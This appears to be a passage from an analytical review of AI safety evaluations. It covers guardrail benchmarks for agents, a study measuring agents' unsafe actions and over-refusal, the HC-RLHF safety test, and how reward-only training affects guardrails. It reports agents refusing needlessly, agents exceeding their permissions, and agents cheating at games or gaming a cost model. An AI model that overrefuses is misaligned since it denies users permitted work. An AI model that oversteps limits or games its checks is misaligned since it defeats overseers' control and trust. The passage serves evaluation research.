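| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
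| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard had the best result on unsafe cases and tied with the best guardrails on benign ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that it lies beyond the frontier of existing guardrails. But its lead over TS-Guard, 72.9% against 66.7%, is a difference of only three cases.

The 95% Wilson intervals are 59–83% for DreamGuard and 53–78% for TS-Guard. The interval for the difference would be −12 to +24 points if the two had faced separate sets of cases, but they faced the same cases, so a paired test is more appropriate. Even in the possibility most favourable to DreamGuard, where it succeeded in every case that TS-Guard did and in three more, the paired test gives p = 0.25.

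Lin and colleagues nevertheless report p < 0.05 for this comparison, using a different paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank. They ran the experiment three times, and treating the runs as 144 separate cases could produce such a value. But repeating the same 48 cases shows how stable the guardrails are on those cases, not how they would do on new ones. If DreamGuard kept its lead of three in 48 and never did worse on any case, reaching 6 to 0 would take 96 different unsafe cases.

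The comparison with no guardrail is much clearer, since the difference between 35 safe outcomes and 9 is far larger than chance would produce. The loss of usefulness is less certain. DreamGuard had two fewer useful outcomes out of 52, but treating the results as separate samples gives an interval from a gain of 7 percentage points to a loss of 15.

In this test, SafePred did no better than chance at choosing which cases to stop. Without a guardrail, 39 of the 48 unsafe cases ended badly. Suppose a program stopped a random 28% of all cases, and a stopped case counts as safe but not useful. The program would prevent 11 of the 39 bad outcomes, bringing safe outcomes to 20, and leave about 35 useful ones. SafePred's results were the same.

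Guardrails also have adjustable thresholds, so results at a single setting can mislead. On recorded rollouts from the same benchmark, PolicyGuard flagged 85% of the unsafe ones and 33% of the safe ones, while DreamGuard flagged 77% and 10%. Neither is better on both measures, so researchers would have to adjust both to the same false-alarm rate to compare them properly.

### Similar safety, different refusals

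Two agents can look equally safe but differ considerably in what they are willing to do. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on simulated office and administrative work while another model pressed them to overstep their authority. In one scenario, the user urges the agent to close a building's permit. A summary lists all the inspections as passed, but the original records show that a fire inspection is still pending. The agent can safely check the records and report the discrepancy.

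Each agent attempted 224 episodes in a part of the study that measured both usefulness and safety. Jia and colleagues counted it as over-refusal when an agent declined or stopped even though a safe step would have advanced the task.

| Agent | Unsafe episodes | Tasks fully or partly completed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 52.2% | 25.9% |
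| GLM-5.1 | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |

The two Claude agents both rarely behaved unsafely, in 2 and 8 episodes, but Haiku refused unnecessarily in 58 episodes and Sonnet in 38. If the episodes are treated as independent, the interval for the difference in unnecessary refusal rates is about 1 to 16 percentage points. A developer who looked only at safety or only at completed tasks would see little reason to prefer either agent. GLM-5.1 completed more tasks and refused less than both but behaved unsafely far more often, so choosing it would mean trading safety for usefulness.

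Llama 3.3 had the lowest over-refusal rate in the study and the highest rate of unsafe episodes. It also completed the fewest tasks, so a low refusal rate does not by itself show that a model is useful.

The usefulness figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. On 160 episodes, pairs of human reviewers agreed about task progress 76% of the time and about over-refusal 83% of the time, so differences of a few points between agents mean little.

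Across the 12 agents, those with fewer unsafe episodes tended to complete more tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between unsafe episodes and completion. More capable models may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that an agent can be made safer without becoming less useful. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks of the time rose with models' general capabilities, which meant a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. To isolate the effect of a training method, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it.

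### A safety test with a stated error rate

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a formal pass-or-fail test to the Safe RLHF method. The method, HC-RLHF, gives a developer the right to say that an unsafe policy will pass no more often than a chosen probability δ, such as 10%. "Unsafe" has a narrow meaning here: the policy's expected cost, according to the cost model, is above the limit. The procedure has four steps:

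1. Divide the available prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy on the first set for the highest reward, under a stricter limit than the real one. Training uses the average cost plus a safety margin, which is larger when costs vary a lot or when the samples are small. This makes the policy more likely to pass later.
3. Generate the final policy's responses to the test prompts, score them with the cost model, and calculate an upper bound on the average cost.
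4. Release the policy if the bound is no higher than the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can go back to the earlier model.

The upper bound is:

U = C̄ + t × s / √m

C̄ is the average cost of the m test responses, s is their standard deviation, and t is a number from a standard statistical table, about 1.28 for a large sample and δ = 10%. If the limit is zero, m is 400 and s is 8, the margin is 1.28 × 8 / 20 ≈ 0.51. A policy with an average cost of −0.8 passes because its upper bound is −0.29. An average of −0.4 is also below the limit, but the upper bound is then +0.11, so the policy fails.

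This is a good way to avoid mistaking a lucky sample for a safe policy, but the proof concerns the cost model's average output, not true harm. If a policy learns to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, C̄ falls and the policy passes more easily. A larger test set doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the cost model's average output more precise.

The limit of zero is also hard to interpret. Safe RLHF uses safety labels to set zero as the boundary of harm, but the cost model in HC-RLHF learns only from comparisons, through the formula:

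P(A is judged more harmful than B) = σ(C_A − C_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The cost model's training objective depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. But a policy with an average cost of −0.8 would then average 4.2 and fail the test. The comparisons can therefore teach the model to rank responses well without giving zero any meaning. Han found the same level problem in a different kind of checker.

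HC-RLHF repeated the procedure 30 times on a small model, with the promised limit on the failure rate, δ, set to 10%. All 30 policies passed and none was judged unsafe, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad policy. With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the limit. The paper also judged failure by the same cost model that the test uses, so the trials do not test whether that model's scores correspond to harm.

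GPT-4 provided a more independent comparison of HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, on 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF model's response more helpful on 55 prompts and the Safe RLHF model's on 30, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, the corresponding counts were 46, 29 and 25. With ties excluded, a two-sided test gives p of about 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.06 for harmlessness. The evidence that the HC-RLHF model is more helpful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is safer, at least for this one pair of trained models.

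The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts after release as those in the test, and it covers only one test of one policy. A developer who retrains after each failure and reuses the test prompts gets extra chances to pass by luck. If each of ten unsafe policies had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 65%.

The test would work just as well with independent labels in place of the cost model. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the office agent's replies and find leaks in 18, or 6%. The upper bound at δ = 10% is about 7.8%, so the agent would meet a 10% limit on actual leaks if the reviewers are right. To support a trade-off claim, the developer would also need a similar test that puts an upper bound on lost usefulness.

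### Whether training on verifiable rewards preserves guardrails

Some researchers argue that choosing a suitable reward can avoid the trade-off between safety and capability. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems, where a program checks the answer. The reward included nothing about safety. The study used 1,418 prompts from five collections to test whether the models had become more willing to comply with harmful requests.

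On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 4.1. In models trained to imitate worked solutions instead, the share rose by 25 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards can improve reasoning and keep a model's guardrails intact.

The pattern behind the average is less reassuring. The table uses Cho and colleagues' results for the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts.

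| Starting model | Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programming, GRPO | 14.3% → 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% → 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% → 15.7% |

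Scores across these six rows fell by an average of 3.9 points, but the whole fall comes from the two rows for one starting model, which already complied with most harmful requests and so had few guardrails to preserve. The other four rows rose by an average of 2.8 points. The largest rise was in the safest starting model, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. That model's results barely changed on the four smaller collections.

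The comparison with imitation is also uneven. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on verifiable rewards improved only from 81.6% to 82.2% on one standard mathematics test, while two models trained by imitation from the same starting point reached 91.6% and 93.2%. Training that changes a model very little would be expected to have little effect on its guardrails. A fairer comparison would stop both kinds of training at the same level of mathematical ability. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B supports the Amazon claim better, since it gained almost 14 points on that test while its harmful responses rose by only 2 points.

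At first sight, all this conflicts with the results of Shen, whose agent broke an explicit limit far more often after training on task reward alone. The theory that Cho and colleagues offer explains why both can be true. They treat a model as choosing between several patterns of response to a prompt. For ideal training with a penalty on drift from the starting model, the change in safety is:

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g / β)

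Here s is the probability that a pattern is safe, g is the probability that it succeeds, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The covariance and the average E[w] are over the starting model's responses. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Independence is plausible for a mathematics problem, where a correct solution is no more dangerous than a wrong one.

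Shen chose tasks where success is not independent of keeping within the limit. Suppose half of the starting agent's rollouts keep within the limit and succeed 70% of the time, while the other half break it and always succeed. With β = 0.1, ideal training would raise the share of violations from 50% to 95%. The same formula that predicts no change for mathematics predicts severe damage when breaking a rule makes success more likely.

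The theory is less helpful for requests outside training. In the ideal case, training on mathematics leaves responses to harmful requests unchanged because it never rewards them. But a real network uses the same parameters for both, so mathematics training can alter its refusals, as it apparently did in the 32-billion-parameter model.

The two studies also measured different behaviour. Cho and colleagues tested whether a model would give harmful information in conversation. They did not test agents with tools, and they did not measure over-refusal. Shen tested whether an agent would exceed its permissions during legitimate work. Some of the damage may extend beyond the training tasks, since on 25 examples from an outside benchmark of games, another agent that Shen trained on task reward alone cheated 68% of the time, compared with 32% for the starting model. (Shen presents these as illustrations,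 so the percentages may not hold for the whole benchmark.)

Neither study ran the other's test. An agent could refuse to explain how to pick a lock and still go over its request limit whenever that gets more work done. A developer who claims that training preserved an agent's safety should therefore test the same policy on both harmful requests and legitimate tasks where breaking a rule gives better results.
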